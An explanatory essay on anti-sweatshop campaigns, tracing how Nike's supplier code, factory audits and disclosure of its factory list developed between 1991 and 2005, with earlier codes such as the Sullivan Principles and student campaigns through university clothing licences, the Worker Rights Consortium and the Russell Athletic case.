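# Anti-sweatshop campaigns and the limits of corporate codes of conduct

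## How brands, factories and codes of conduct fit together

Anti-sweatshop campaigns are efforts by unions, students, churches and other groups to hold clothing and footwear companies responsible for conditions in their suppliers' factories. In the 1990s campaigners accused Nike and other well-known companies of profiting from low pay, forced overtime and child labour. The companies usually responded with a code of conduct, a set of rules on matters such as pay, hours and safety that a factory must accept to get the company's orders. Inspectors then check whether the factory complies. *Does Monitoring Improve Labor Standards?* (Locke, Qin and Brause, 2006), a study of Nike's suppliers, cites a World Bank estimate that more than 1,000 corporate codes existed by 2003. AI developers now write their own safety policies, and the factory codes offer a long record of how company-written promises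 work out.

### Who makes the shoes

In the clothing trade, a brand is a company that designs and markets goods under its own name and usually buys them from factories it does not own. The company that runs the factory is the supplier. A supplier with more orders than it can fill may pass some of the work to a subcontractor, with or without telling the brand.

The arrangement is older than global outsourcing. According to GAO's *Garment Industry* (1994), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, fewer than 1,000 American garment manufacturers divided their production among about 20,000 contractors and subcontractors. These firms could cut the cloth, sew it or assemble the whole garment. They entered and left the business easily and competed fiercely on price.

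Nike did the same thing overseas. According to company legend, co-founder Phil Knight noticed as a business student in the early 1960s that Japanese firms were winning the American electronics market with cheap, well-made goods, while the leading shoe companies still ran their own factories in high-cost countries. His firm began by importing Japanese running shoes. When Japanese costs rose in the 1970s, it opened factories in Maine and New Hampshire, then closed them, and by 1982 it was buying 86% of its athletic shoes from South Korea and Taiwan. When costs rose there too, Nike urged its suppliers to open plants in Indonesia, China and Vietnam, and guaranteed them orders if they did.

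Locke and colleagues report that by about 2005, more than 800 factories in 51 countries made Nike's products and employed over 600,000 people. Nike itself employed 24,291 people, most of them in the United States, or about one for every 25 workers in its suppliers' factories.

Nike's influence over those factories varied widely. Only about 70 of the suppliers made shoes, mostly in large Asian plants with expensive equipment, and Nike had dealt with some of their Korean and Taiwanese owners for years. Another 576 factories made clothing. Garment factories are cheap to set up, fashions change quickly, and most of Nike's clothing suppliers also sewed for other brands, often its competitors, in the same factories. A brand in that position may be one of several customers and may not order again the next season.

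### The vocabulary of factory standards

GAO found no definition of "sweatshop" in US federal law in 1988, so its staff defined it as a business that regularly violates both wage or child labour laws and safety or health laws. Their 1994 definition was looser, covering any employer that violates more than one federal or state labour law from a list that included minimum wage, overtime and workers' compensation. Both definitions require lawbreaking, but campaigners often use the word more broadly, because a factory can obey every local law and still pay too little to live on.

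A code of conduct may require factories to pay a minimum wage or a living wage. A minimum wage is the lowest rate the law allows. A living wage is what a worker has to earn, in normal hours, to afford a decent standard of living for a family in that country. That is roughly the definition that the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN's labour agency, adopted in 2024, and the international union confederation ITUC welcomed it in *ILO agreement on living wage definition "a leap forward for social justice"*. Several organisations publish estimates of the living wage, but ACCA, an accountants' association, points out that no location has a single authoritative figure. Somebody therefore has to choose a figure before an inspector can check whether a factory pays a living wage, whereas the law already sets the minimum wage.

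Freedom of association is the right of workers to form and join unions and to bargain collectively. Fair Wear, a multistakeholder initiative (a body that companies govern jointly with other groups), bases its wording in *Freedom of association and the right to collective bargaining* on ILO Conventions 87 and 98. Where national law restricts unions, Fair Wear asks the company to help workers find a parallel and independent way to organise. There was a long dispute over whether the right includes striking. The International Court of Justice concluded on 21 May 2026 that Convention 87 protects strikes, as Bogg (2026) explains in *The Right to Strike in the International Court of Justice*, though the court's advisory opinions are not binding.

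A supplier code sets the conditions a factory must meet to do business with a brand, and these can be detailed. Levi Strauss & Co.'s *2025 Supplier Code of Conduct Implementation Guidebook* (2025) runs to nearly 300 pages and covers the minimum age for work (15, or higher where local law requires), dormitories, ventilation, asbestos handling and much else. A social audit is an inspection of the factory against such a code or against the law. Levi Strauss recommends some combination of walking the floor, reading records, interviewing managers and gathering information from workers and outsiders, since any one method may miss what is happening in the factory.

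Remediation means correcting the violations an audit finds. Levi Strauss wants the gravest ones, including forced labour, underage workers and pay below the legal minimum, corrected immediately. Factories have one month to fix problems such as unpaid overtime premiums or inadequate emergency exits, and a factory that misses this deadline moves into the gravest category. They have two months to fix less serious breaches, and four to six months for matters such as incomplete written policies. The company will not place orders with a new supplier that has a violation in the gravest category. It tries to keep existing suppliers and to leave only if the factory is unwilling or unable to correct the problem. This protects workers' jobs, but it also gives factories less reason to fear losing the contract.

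### Where codes came from

The best-known early code was the Sullivan Principles, written for American companies operating in apartheid South Africa rather than for clothing makers. Leon Sullivan, a Baptist minister and civil rights leader on the board of General Motors, launched it on 1 March 1977. Twelve companies signed at first, agreeing to six points that included desegregating their workplaces and giving equal pay for equal work. The code did not mention Black trade unions, partly because business objected, according to *An Exercise in the Art of the Possible* (2023), a history of the code on the South African shop floor.

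Financial pressure brought more companies in. Students were demanding that universities sell their shares in companies with South African operations, and the universities, which wanted a way to tell good companies from bad, turned to Sullivan's list. Seidman (2003), in *Monitoring Multinationals*, counts 112 signatories by 1985 out of about 250 American companies in the country. The signatories paid a Massachusetts firm, Arthur D. Little, to grade them. The firm did no research of its own and relied mostly on figures the companies sent in.

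Managers wanted good grades, and some had bonuses that depended on them. Within five years they had learned that spending on Black communities was the surest way to earn a good grade, so they bought ambulances and adopted schools. Nobody measured whether the money did any good. The Black, Coloured and Asian share of supervisory staff rose from 3% in 1977 to 16% in 1993, but Seidman finds no evidence that the signatories narrowed the pay gap between Black and white workers. Many of the companies with consistently top ratings never recognised a Black union, even though the code had expanded to cover freedom of association. Sullivan abandoned the approach in 1987 and called on American companies to leave South Africa.

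Workers and unionists at Ford, Colgate-Palmolive and elsewhere held their employers to the promises in company codes and used them in their own campaigns. Even a weak code was therefore of some use to people who were already organised, although they gained little from it at first.

Sullivan's code dealt with companies' own subsidiaries and affiliates. In 1991, Levi Strauss applied the idea to factories it did not own. It had long sewn most of its clothes itself, but by then it also used almost 700 outside contractors, chiefly in Asia and Latin America, and dealt with them mainly over quality and delivery. *Levi Strauss & Co. Global Sourcing Guidelines* (Baron and Adams, 1994) reports that some executives feared for the company's image. The new guidelines had one part for judging countries and another, the "Terms of Engagement", for judging contractors. A companion case study, *Levi Strauss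 & Co. Terms of Engagement Audits* (Baron, 1994), explains that the company then had to inspect every contractor, so it drew up a standard form and trained its own staff to use it. In *The jeans icon Levi Strauss is also a pioneer of supply chain responsibility*, a Levi Strauss executive later told Reuters Events that competitors had laughed because they expected the cost to ruin the company. Nike had its own code within a year of Levi Strauss's guidelines.

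Most countries have labour laws and officials to enforce them, yet companies such as jeans makers also inspect factories. Seidman attributes this change to dependence on investment. A government that needs foreign companies for jobs, technology and access to markets is reluctant to burden them, and may even set up free trade zones where its labour laws do not apply. Rich countries also had trouble enforcing their laws. Between 1989 and 1993 the US Labor Department's wage inspectorate shrank from 970 investigators to 804, while the number of employers it covered grew by about 6%. The department needed a court injunction to hold back goods that a contractor had made illegally, and the goods could be gone before it got one. From about 1992 it began encouraging manufacturers to oversee their contractors voluntarily. GAO approved, but added that if this failed, Congress might have to make manufacturers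 jointly liable for wages that bankrupt contractors owed.

### From public pressure to the factory floor

A code of conduct is supposed to work in steps. Outsiders put pressure on a brand, and the brand responds with a written promise. Inspectors then check factories against that promise and report violations. The brand rewards factories that comply and punishes those that do not, which gives factories a reason to improve. Audit results should also reach the public, so that the pressure continues.

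Pressure on companies requires people who care for long enough and know whom to blame. In telephone surveys, two-thirds of American consumers said they cared how their goods were made, but Seidman cautions that such answers may not match what people buy. Boycotts suit products with a visible label and an easy substitute. They have worked better against shops that sell to college students, such as Gap, than against Wal-Mart, whose customers watch prices more closely. In the South African case, large institutional shareholders exerted pressure that scattered shoppers probably could not have.

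A code of conduct helps workers only if it covers the things that harm them. Brand employees usually write these codes with customers in mind, and workers rarely have a say. This is how a code for apartheid South Africa could leave out Black unions.

Inspection relies on violations being visible and on inspectors having the skill to spot them and no reason to ignore them. The brand must also know where its goods are made. Levi Strauss ranks falsified records and unauthorised subcontracting among the most serious violations, which suggests that it expects to encounter both.

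Rewards and punishments depend on the brand's bargaining power and its willingness to use that power against a supplier that may charge little and deliver on time. In the Nike factories for which Locke and colleagues had figures, Nike's orders took up an average of 47% of capacity. The other customers often had their own codes, which were not always compatible. Some suppliers had to move their fire extinguishers depending on which brand's auditor was coming.

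The last assumption is that the factory can do what the code requires. A manager who is willing to limit overtime may be unable to if the plant schedules its work badly or the brand changes an order late. The factory may also improve only what the inspector measures, as companies in South Africa did when they bought ambulances.

### Gap-filler, substitute or supplement

Scholars disagree about how codes affect other sources of protection for workers, chiefly governments and unions. Those most favourable to codes argue that if a government cannot or will not inspect its factories, a brand's inspector displaces nobody, and private monitoring may even strengthen public enforcement. Archon Fung, Dara O'Rourke and Charles Sabel took this argument furthest, proposing a scheme in which brands would compete for good ratings and monitoring groups for credibility, so that standards would rise over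 time. One objection draws on South Africa, where companies accepted tougher rules because activists kept rejecting the code and demanding that the companies leave the country, rather than because they were competing for ratings.

Critics such as the sociologist Jill Esbenshade reply that codes crowd out stronger remedies. They argue that a code exists to protect a brand from lawsuits and bad publicity, and that it lets governments and companies put off the unions and laws that would give workers power of their own. The South African record gives this charge some support, since American businessmen hoped the Sullivan Principles would head off legislation in Washington, but Congress still imposed sanctions in 1986. Seidman, who calls codes "a feeble substitute" for national regulation, wants labour activists to work on rebuilding the state's role. It is hard to know what would have happened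 without a code, but the charge is much stronger where a law or a union was achievable than where neither was.

Locke and colleagues think the debate over private versus public regulation is misconceived. They would keep the audits and make them more open, but add outside pressure from governments, unions or campaigners. They would also give suppliers practical help with scheduling, quality and efficiency, so that factories have less need for excessive overtime. This is probably the easiest of the positions to agree with, but it is also the hardest to test, because when several measures are introduced together and conditions improve, it is difficult to tell whether the code contributed.

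## How Nike moved from denial to publishing its factory list, 1991 to 2005

In the early 1990s Nike denied responsibility for the people who made its shoes, but by 2005 it was publishing the names and addresses of the factories that employed them. It made most of its concessions during this period soon after an embarrassing news story.

### Indonesian pay slips and the first code

Much of the early criticism came from Jeff Ballinger, an American labour activist who lived in Indonesia and, according to Willamette Week's *Nike's Achilles' Heel*, took up the cause of strikers at factories that made Nike shoes. In August 1992 Harper's Magazine printed *The new free-trade heel*, his analysis of a monthly pay slip belonging to a worker named Sadisah (Ballinger, 1992). He calculated that she earned just under 14 cents an hour, less than the Indonesian government's figure for "minimum physical need".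 She had worked 63 hours of overtime for an extra 2 cents an hour. He estimated that the labour in a pair of shoes selling for $80 in the United States cost about 12 cents, and contrasted this with the $20 million that Nike was reportedly paying Michael Jordan.

A month later the Albert Shanker Institute's *Sneakers and Sneaks* (1992), an opinion column, retold the story for American readers and linked it to the 65,000 US footwear workers who had lost their jobs as production moved abroad. The link helped the story spread, but it also helped Nike argue, as it did for years, that American unions were behind the allegations because they did not want jobs to go overseas.

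Nike's first answer to its critics, according to a course text from MIT OpenCourseWare, was "This is not our fault or our problem; these are contractors". This was legally correct, since Nike did not own the factories. Phil Knight, its chief executive, later traced the attitude to the company's beginnings, when it bought less than a tenth of the output of two Japanese factories and felt lucky that they would make its designs at all. By the 1990s, Nike had far more influence over its suppliers. It could hardly claim to know nothing about factory conditions, because it had placed its own employees in its main suppliers' new Southeast Asian plants to oversee quality and production, as Locke and colleagues describe.

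Nike wrote its code of conduct in 1992, the year of the Harper's article. It told suppliers to obey local rules on wages, overtime, health, safety and the environment, and not to put workers at risk of physical harm. The code cost Nike little because the duties fell on suppliers, and it did not address Ballinger's complaint that the going wage in Indonesia was too low to live on. In 1994 Nike hired the accounting firm Ernst & Young to check compliance. Critics objected that Nike was paying its own inspector. In a 1998 speech quoted at length in Wilsey and Lichtig's *The Nike Controversy*, Knight called this objection "pretty funny", arguing that an accounting firm exists only because it is independent.

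### The football photographs and the shareholder vote

Ballinger's story reached many more people in 1996. The television presenter Kathie Lee Gifford wept on air over reports that children had sewn goods sold under her name, and American reporters began asking where other clothes came from. In June, Life magazine ran a photograph of a young Pakistani boy stitching a Nike football.

Nike's accounts of this episode are hard to reconcile. In its first corporate responsibility report, Nike (2001) wrote "we blew it". It explained that it had begun ordering balls from the city of Sialkot in 1995, had learned by that autumn that village contractors sometimes used children, and had "reversed course". Yet in September 1996 Knight told shareholders that a shipment bought that year had come from a subcontractor using child labour in "horrible conditions". In 1998 he said that child labour had never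 been a problem in Nike's history.

Nike did make real changes, however. It moved production to a single contractor, Saga Sports, which built stitching centres near the villages and agreed to hire nobody under 18. By 2001 the eight centres employed several thousand people and provided free lunches, a clinic and day care. But these changes covered only one product from one city, and Nike mostly sold shoes and clothes.

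The first formal test of whether Nike's shareholders wanted the company to do more came in September 1996, when they voted on a resolution from the United Methodist Church's pension fund to require an independent review of the overseas factories. *Nike Says Group Will Have Chance To Review Asian Factories* (Baum, 1996) reports that they rejected it, and that Knight then promised Nike would itself invite an independent group to visit within a year and would publish the findings. He also said that the factories were clean and that workers throughout Indonesia earned double the minimum wage. His promise gave the Methodists a version of what they wanted, but Nike would choose the reviewer, the timing and the terms.

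At that point the scandal was not costing Nike much business. At the same meeting, executives announced the company's first quarter with more than $2 billion in revenue, and orders for the next five months were up a record 66%.

### Andrew Young's tour

In January 1997, Nike hired Andrew Young to examine how its code of conduct was working. Young, a veteran of the civil rights movement, had been US ambassador to the United Nations and mayor of Atlanta, and now ran a consulting firm. He spent 15 days in Asia and visited 12 factories.

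Young presented his report in June. Shorrock (1997) writes in *Report on Nike mostly positive* that Young found no "systematic abuses" in factories he called clean, organised, adequately ventilated and well lit. But Young also found that few workers understood the code, which he had not seen displayed on the factory floors, and that few managers spoke the workers' language, which discouraged complaints. He recommended better grievance procedures, an outside ombudsman and some form of third-party monitoring. Nike agreed to adopt his suggestions and try independent monitoring. It then bought full-page newspaper advertisements to publicise his conclusion that it was "doing a good job".

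Critics attacked both Young's methods and his silence on pay, and *Business and Human Rights in a Time of Change* (Avery, 1999) sets out their objections. Nike had paid Young but would not disclose the fee. He had spent only three or four hours in each factory, on visits announced in advance, and had interviewed workers on the premises through Nike's interpreters. Two Asian human rights groups pointed out that Chinese workers would assume a well-dressed foreigner introduced by their managers was from the company, and would be afraid to complain to him.

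According to Avery, Young said he lacked expertise on wages and argued that governments should set minimum standards. This was a weak reason for leaving out the subject altogether, because he could have reported what workers earned and what food and rent cost nearby without a theory of fair pay. An official of Vietnam's state-controlled union federation made roughly that comparison for Shorrock, saying that the $45 monthly minimum wage could support a family with one child only if the other parent also worked.

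The good publicity lasted less than five months. In November 1997 the press obtained an Ernst & Young audit that described toxic fumes and illegal hours at a Vietnamese factory Andrew Young had not visited. Nike had received that audit in January, before his trip.

### What Knight promised in May 1998

By the following spring Nike's share price had fallen by almost half in a year, it was laying off staff, and a Californian activist had sued it for misleading the public about its factories. On 12 May 1998 Knight told the National Press Club in Washington that Nike's product had "become synonymous with slave wages, forced overtime and arbitrary abuse". He then announced six changes.

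The minimum age would rise to 18 in shoe factories and 16 in clothing and equipment factories. Air in the shoe factories would have to meet the standards of the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). NGOs would take part in monitoring the factories, and Nike would publish summaries of the results. The other three pledges were free schooling for shoe workers outside working hours, small-business loans for about 4,000 families in four countries, and money for university research and public forums. The promise to publish seems to have been the weakest, since it is missing from the list of initiatives in *Corporate Responsibility*, a chapter of Nike's 1998 annual report, which refers instead to an eventual system of "independent certification".

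The New York Times praised the plan in an editorial. *Nike's Initiative to Improve Factory Conditions* (Danielle Knight, 1998), a dispatch for the news agency IPS, quotes a more divided reaction from Medea Benjamin, director of the San Francisco human rights group Global Exchange. She welcomed the air standards and the independent monitoring but noted that "nothing was said about ensuring a livable wage". Phil Knight put the cost of the package at "several million dollars", while Nike's advertising budget was around a billion dollars.

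Nike remained hostile to some of its critics after the speech. In January 1999 a vice-president, Joseph Ha, wrote to the head of Vietnam's union federation that certain American rights groups, and a Vietnamese refugee working with them, were using Nike as a first step towards changing the country's political system. The federation's newsletter printed the letter. Thuyen Nguyen, who ran the small group Vietnam Labor Watch, said his sources in the country then stopped talking to him because Nike had made it dangerous to monitor its factories. Nike responded that the views were Ha's alone.

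### The pledges three years later

In May 2001 Global Exchange published a 105-page assessment of the six promises. The group was hostile to Nike and had campaigned against it for years, but Nike's own report from that year confirms more of the criticism than one might expect.

Nike did best on air quality. Connor (2001), in *Still Waiting For Nike To Do It*, credits the company with "important progress" in cutting the use of toxic chemicals. He objected that managers knew about tests in advance and could change the chemicals used that day, that Nike did not regularly publish the results, and that independent experts still found serious hazards on their rare visits. Company figures and reports from the time nevertheless suggest a large change. At Tae Kwang Vina, the Vietnamese factory in the leaked audit, the share of workers with nose and throat complaints reportedly fell from 86% in 1997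 to 18% in 1998. A Nike press release (2005) put solvent use at 16 grams per pair of shoes, down from 340 in 1995. The 1995 baseline shows that Nike was already replacing solvents before the speech, so the pledge probably sped up the work rather than started it.

The age limits were harder to verify. Connor wrote that evidence of workers under 16 kept emerging. In October 2000 the BBC broadcast film of three workers at a Cambodian supplier who said they were under 15. Nike and its monitors checked all 3,800 employees' records and interviewed anyone whose age looked doubtful. But a false proof of age cost about $5 in Cambodia, and Nike admitted that it still could not be sure of the workers' ages and stopped buying from the factory. By 2005 its audits rarely found workers below its limits, and neither did those of the Fair Labor Association (FLA), a monitoring body that Nike and other brands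 had joined. Age checks depend on documents, so this finding means most in countries with reliable birth records.

Campaigners cared most about the monitoring pledge, and by 2001 Nike had largely failed to keep it. In three years, one non-profit organisation had audited one factory. Nike could not name the NGOs that would monitor regularly or give a date for publishing summaries of the monitoring. It had released some unflattering material, including reports by visiting students and a survey of Indonesian workers by a partnership Nike had helped to found. The survey revealed disturbing levels of harassment that Nike's inspectors and outside auditors had missed, and Nike admitted that its monitoring was inadequate. It planned to have FLA-approved monitors visit 10% of its factories each year.

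Regular publication began five years after Knight's speech, when the Fair Labor Association's *2003 annual public report* (2003) provided the first public account of monitoring at seven member companies. By 2005 the FLA was auditing about 5% of Nike's active factories a year, half the rate Nike had planned. At that pace, an average factory would have an outside inspection once every twenty years.

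The three remaining pledges mattered less. According to a Global Exchange statement in Green Left's *Still waiting for Nike to do it* (2001), fewer than 2% of workers had taken part in the education programme, mainly because they could not afford to give up overtime for an unpaid class. The loans went to people outside the factories. Nike had held one public forum and, by Global Exchange's account, had refused to let reputable academics do research in its suppliers' factories.

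Knight told reporters that Nike had made "significant strides" and done more than any other company in its industry, but he did not answer these points one by one, at least in the press. According to The Seattle Times' *Nike chief falls short on pledge to labor* (2001), he and two senior managers added that problems were bound to arise among half a million workers in more than 50 countries. That is a fair defence against a charge of isolated abuses, but it does not explain why Nike chose to arrange only one NGO audit.

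### Publishing the factory list

Campaigners had long wanted to know where the factories were, because without an address, a union or local NGO could not check a brand's claims about a factory. Brands replied that the list was a trade secret that competitors could use to copy designs or take over the best suppliers.

Nike disclosed its factories in two stages. In 2000, under pressure from students, it named the roughly 100 factories that made clothing with university logos. On 13 April 2005 it put the names and addresses of more than 700 factories online, covering everything sold under the Nike brand but not its subsidiaries, such as Converse and Cole Haan. It released the list with its *Corporate Responsibility Report* (2004), the company's first since 2001. Nike had stopped reporting while it fought the Californian lawsuit Kasky v. Nike.

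Nike's stated reason was that if every brand published its list, those that used the same factories could share audits, agree on common standards and spend more time correcting problems. Hannah Jones, Nike's head of corporate responsibility, said that the existing system had to be "fundamentally transformed". Nike had already been giving its list to the FLA in confidence since 1999.

The Maquila Solidarity Network's *Nike Corporate Responsibility Report 2005* (2005), an assessment by a Canadian labour rights group, called the disclosure "a major breakthrough". The group argued that if a company that had invested so much in its designs could name its factories, other companies could no longer justify withholding their lists as trade secrets. It also noted that Nike published its audit results by region rather than by factory, so readers could look up a factory's address but not its results.

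Nike's disclosure weakened its rivals' excuses for keeping factory names secret, but some large competitors kept using them for another decade. Adidas told the trade magazine Workforce in 2005 that confidentiality agreements prevented it from naming its suppliers, though it was discussing the matter with unions and shareholders. Gap considered the names of its 3,000 factories proprietary. Levi Strauss published a list later that year, but Gap did not do so until 2016.

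### What moved the company

Knight's account in the 2005 report places Nike's first reforms before the criticism, but that order is doubtful. In the first "chapter", he wrote, Nike improved its factories and wrote codes "behind closed doors". Critics appeared only in the second, and Nike set about making things better after "a bumpy original response, an error for which yours truly was responsible", an unusually direct apology for a chief executive. But journalists were criticising the Indonesian factories from 1991, the year before the code. Most of the later steps also followed outside pressure: the Pakistani stitching centres came after Nike had learned of children sewing its balls, the Young review after a shareholder resolution, and the 1998 air standards after the leaked audit.

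Nobody has shown how many customers Nike lost over its factories, although falling sales are the usual explanation for the 1998 speech. American shoe sales had slowed by the annual meeting of September 1997, which Sports Business Daily (1997) describes as largely taken up with allegations of abuse. According to MIT, executives saw the share price drop as media coverage grew. But Danielle Knight attributed the drop to a glut of shoes and the Asian financial crisis, and orders had set a record in 1996, soon after the football photograph appeared. Executives may still have acted because they believed the stories were hurting the company. Falling sales cannot explain the 2005 disclosure, since revenue had just risen from $10.7 billion to $12.3 billion in a year.

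There is little sign that Nike had trouble recruiting. Knight wrote in 2001 that friends and relatives often asked employees about the company's labour practices, but he did not mention anyone turning down a job.

There is stronger evidence that university contracts led Nike to disclose factories, but it covers only the 100 or so college factories and does not explain why Nike named the other 600. Nike wrote that it named the college factories "to respond to college requests", but in the same sentence called this an "independent decision". Investors never won a vote, but an official of the Methodist pension fund, whose resolution had failed in 1996, sat on the committee that reviewed the 2005 report before publication.

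Bad press accounts for more of Nike's steps than anything else, and it also helps to explain their content. Nike introduced the age limits in response to a photograph of a child, and the air standards in response to a report of toxic fumes. It made no pledge on wages, although they had been the subject of the first exposé.

Cost is probably the reason. Global Exchange and its allies wanted average pay to rise from about $1.60 a day to $3. For 500,000 workers on 300 days a year, the raise would have cost some $210 million annually, nearly half of Nike's profit of $451 million in the 1999 financial year. Shoppers or other brands might have borne part of that, but the total was still many times the cost of Knight's whole package. McCall (1998) reported in *Nike shareholders reject wage proposal* that shareholders also rejected a proposal to tie executives' pay more closely to factory wages in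 September 1998, four months after the speech.

Nike's stated goal was still to pay the legal minimum wage. It said that there was no agreed definition of a living wage, and that a company acting alone would raise its prices, shrink its margins and create fewer jobs. The second argument has some force for a single brand, but much less for an agreement among all brands. Nike pointed to Indonesia, where its shoe factories raised their lowest wage four times during the financial crisis of 1998 and 1999. Ballinger answered that prices had risen faster. In dollars, daily pay had dropped from $2.46 to about $1, according to AlterNet's *Sweaty Sneakers* (2000), so Nike's Indonesian labour costs fell by tens of millions even after the increases. In 2006 the Maquila Solidarity Network found that Nike's code still had no living-wage requirement.

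Unions made little more headway. The code recognised the right to form unions, but Connor listed more than a dozen suppliers in Asia, Europe and Central America where he said Nike had failed to stop managers from suppressing them. In 2005 Nike named freedom of association as one of four problems it had not solved, along with wages, hours and harassment. It did not promise to keep buying from a factory whose workers organised. It was also making 36% of its shoes in China, where independent unions were illegal.

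## How students used university clothing licences

The first factories Nike named were those that made college clothing, and its college customers had power over it that ordinary shoppers lacked. A company that wants to sell a sweatshirt with a university's name or logo needs a licence from the university, for which it pays royalties. The company, known as the licensee, usually buys the sweatshirts from a factory and resells them to shops. The university can write labour terms into the licence and end it if the company breaks them.

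Pozen (2011), then head of the US Justice Department's antitrust division, listed the usual terms of university codes in a letter about a later scheme. Factories must obey local labour law and pay the legal minimum or the prevailing industry wage, whichever is higher. They may not require more than 12 hours of overtime a week, or less if the law sets a lower limit. They must respect freedom of association, and licensees must disclose the factories' locations. Apart from the disclosure rule, many of these terms could have come from a brand's own supplier code. But a licensee that ignores a university's code has broken a contract, unlike a brand that ignores its own code, which is not accountable to any particular party.

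A campus campaign has to persuade one nearby official, the university's president or chancellor, while a consumer boycott needs thousands of strangers to give up a product and keep doing so. That official's decision can take a company's entire line of the university's goods off the market. Many universities also used the same agent, the Collegiate Licensing Company, so a stricter code at one of them could spread to the rest. Democracy Now!'s *Students Protest Sweatshop Labor* put the college market at $2.5 billion in 2000. Nike had leverage too, because it supplied equipment and money to university sports teams and could withdraw this support.

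### From the Duke sit-in to a new monitor

In November 1998 the Collegiate Licensing Company published a code for clothing companies. The code banned several abuses, but according to *The Nike Protests*, Hoyapedia's history of the Georgetown University campaign, it did not require a living wage or the disclosure of factory addresses. United Students Against Sweatshops (USAS), a network of campus groups formed that year, campaigned for both.

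Students at Duke University occupied an administrative office in January 1999. To end the sit-in, Duke agreed to press the licensing company for a tougher code over the next year, according to The Chronicle of Higher Education (1999). The written agreement called the existing code "flawed" because it let licensees conceal their factories.

The protests reached more than 100 campuses that academic year, according to *Campus Anti-Sweatshop Movement* (The American Prospect, 2001). Students coordinated through an email list. In July the University of Michigan told its suppliers to name all their factories by 1 January 2000, according to the Global Nonviolent Action Database. *Nike Releases Locations, Names of 42 College Apparel Factories* (Ginsberg, 1999) reported that Nike had disclosed the sites in October, before the deadline, after pressure from students at Michigan, Duke and three other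 universities it supplied. The college list grew to about 100 factories the following year.

The addresses were of little use unless someone the students trusted visited the factories. Companies had seats on the FLA's board, so USAS designed a monitor without them, the Worker Rights Consortium (WRC). In February 2000 students occupied the chancellor's office at the University of Wisconsin with seven demands. He granted one, that the university join the WRC, and Michigan and Indiana University joined the same day. By April 45 universities backed the WRC, according to Literary Hub's *The Student Movements That Went Toe-to-Toe With Nike*, an extract from a book by the journalist Joshua Hunt.

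### How the Worker Rights Consortium works

Universities provide most of the Worker Rights Consortium's (WRC) money. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2020) gives the annual fee as 1% of a university's gross licensing revenue, with a minimum of $1,500 and a maximum of $50,000. These fees brought in about 65% of the WRC's revenue, on a budget of roughly $2 million, and government and foundation grants provided another 25%. The WRC accepts no contributions from companies or unions. Affiliated universities must adopt a labour code, work to put it into their licences and ask licensees for a factory list every quarter.

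The Worker Rights Consortium's board has 18 members. University administrators, USAS and an advisory council of labour rights experts elect six each. According to the consortium's *Governance* page, the students serve for one year, the administrators for two, and the experts for as long as their council wants them. Because they can stay longer, the experts probably have more influence than six votes alone would give them.

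Most investigations depend on workers coming forward. The WRC and local NGOs teach workers what the university codes require and how to complain confidentially. Investigators then interview workers away from the factory, in places the workers choose, because people speak less freely where a manager may be watching. They also read whatever records they can get and try to inspect the factory, which usually requires the licensee's help. Before publishing, the WRC generally gives the licensee a chance to correct the violations. It asks the licensee to keep buying from the factory in the meantime, because workers who complain could otherwise lose their jobs.

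This method can uncover serious abuses on a small budget, but it cannot show how common they are. Pharis Harvey, a labour rights advocate on the FLA's board, thought the two monitors were compatible but complained that the WRC's reports "come out in a somewhat random way". The University of Oregon Senate's *Final Report* (2001) quotes him in a section that favours the FLA for its more systematic inspections. The GW Hatchet, George Washington University's student newspaper, found that the university's licensees listed more than 2,000 factories, of which the WRC had investigated little more than a dozen.

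### Phil Knight and the University of Oregon

Knight had studied at the University of Oregon and had given it $50 million. On 4 April 2000 six students locked arms across the entrance to its main administrative building, with a crowd of protesters behind them. Eight days later the university's president, Dave Frohnmayer, signed it up to the WRC. On 24 April Knight announced that he would make "no further donations of any kind". He had reportedly pledged $30 million towards an $80 million stadium renovation (Romano 2000, Oregon Daily Emerald).

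Knight objected that the WRC gave companies no role, had no procedures and was not independent. He also argued that no university could meet the WRC's living-wage standard for its own kitchen staff and groundskeepers. This was awkward for the universities, but irrelevant to whether the factories were breaking the code. The WRC's later rules, at least, did not require affiliates to include a living wage in their codes.

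Nike honoured its own contract with Oregon but retaliated elsewhere. It stopped supplying Brown University's hockey teams and broke off talks with Michigan over a deal worth up to $26 million. Michigan's athletics director called the university's position "one hell of an expensive stand", according to Times Higher Education's *Nike pulls out of colleges* (2000). Some other universities considered backing away from the WRC.

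Oregon backed away from the WRC after the university's lawyer raised legal questions about it, and in October 2000 Frohnmayer announced that he would not pay the membership fee. In February 2001 the state board of higher education barred Oregon's public universities from setting business conditions of this kind, and Frohnmayer accepted the lawyer's view that this ruled out full membership. Knight resumed his donations that September, as GlobeSt's *Knight Reinstates Alma Mater's Princely Allowance* (2001) reported. By then the delay had added $5 million to the cost of the stadium.

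It is hard to prove that the university gave in to get the money, because the board's policy also kept Oregon out of the FLA, which Knight supported. But any university with a large donor in the clothing business would have seen a warning in the order of events. Few had a donor like Knight, and the WRC kept growing, to about 181 affiliates by 2011.

### Russell Athletic in Honduras

The largest test of the licences involved Russell Athletic, a sportswear company owned by Fruit of the Loom. Russell ran its own factories in Honduras, so it could not blame a supplier. In 2007 it dismissed 145 workers at two plants in Choloma where employees were forming unions. Russell called these economic layoffs, but the WRC concluded that they were retaliation. After heavy pressure from universities, Russell asked the FLA for a second investigation, which reached the same conclusion. By then several universities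 had sent notices suspending or ending Russell's licence. The company agreed to recognise the unions, paid about $150,000 in back wages and offered to rehire the workers, 62 of whom accepted.

Russell closed one of the two plants in spring 2008. The WRC did not object, because Russell had evidence that it had decided on the closure before the union existed, and the workers could transfer to the other plant, Jerzees de Honduras. The new union there began negotiating its first contract in July. The company's final offer would have raised base pay by a total of 16 cents a day over three years. The union declared an impasse on 3 October, and five days later Russell announced that it would close this plant too.

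Russell blamed the plant's closure on weak business in the fleece clothing made there. For the Worker Rights Consortium's *Assessment Jerzees de Honduras (Russell Corporation)* (2008), investigators interviewed 59 production workers and three supervisors. They gathered accounts of managers threatening to close the plant because of the union, and of managers later admitting that this was the motive. The investigators concluded that hostility to the union had been a significant factor in the closure. They did not try to show that Russell's business reason was false, which they could not have done without access to its records.

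The FLA disagreed, even though its own investigator, the labour law expert Adrian Goldin, had found that the union's existence and activity determined the closure "at least to a significant extent". A second consultant found a plausible economic case for closing the plant. In its summary the FLA acknowledged other violations of freedom of association but cleared the closure itself. This account comes from *FLA Report on Russell Case*, a memo by Scott Nova, director of the rival Worker Rights Consortium (WRC), but it quotes Goldin directly. The two bodies applied different tests. Demand for fleece may well have fallen, and Russell may also have chosen this plant because of its union. A company can nearly always find a good business reason for a closure, so the WRC's test protects workers much more than one that accepts any such reason as an excuse.

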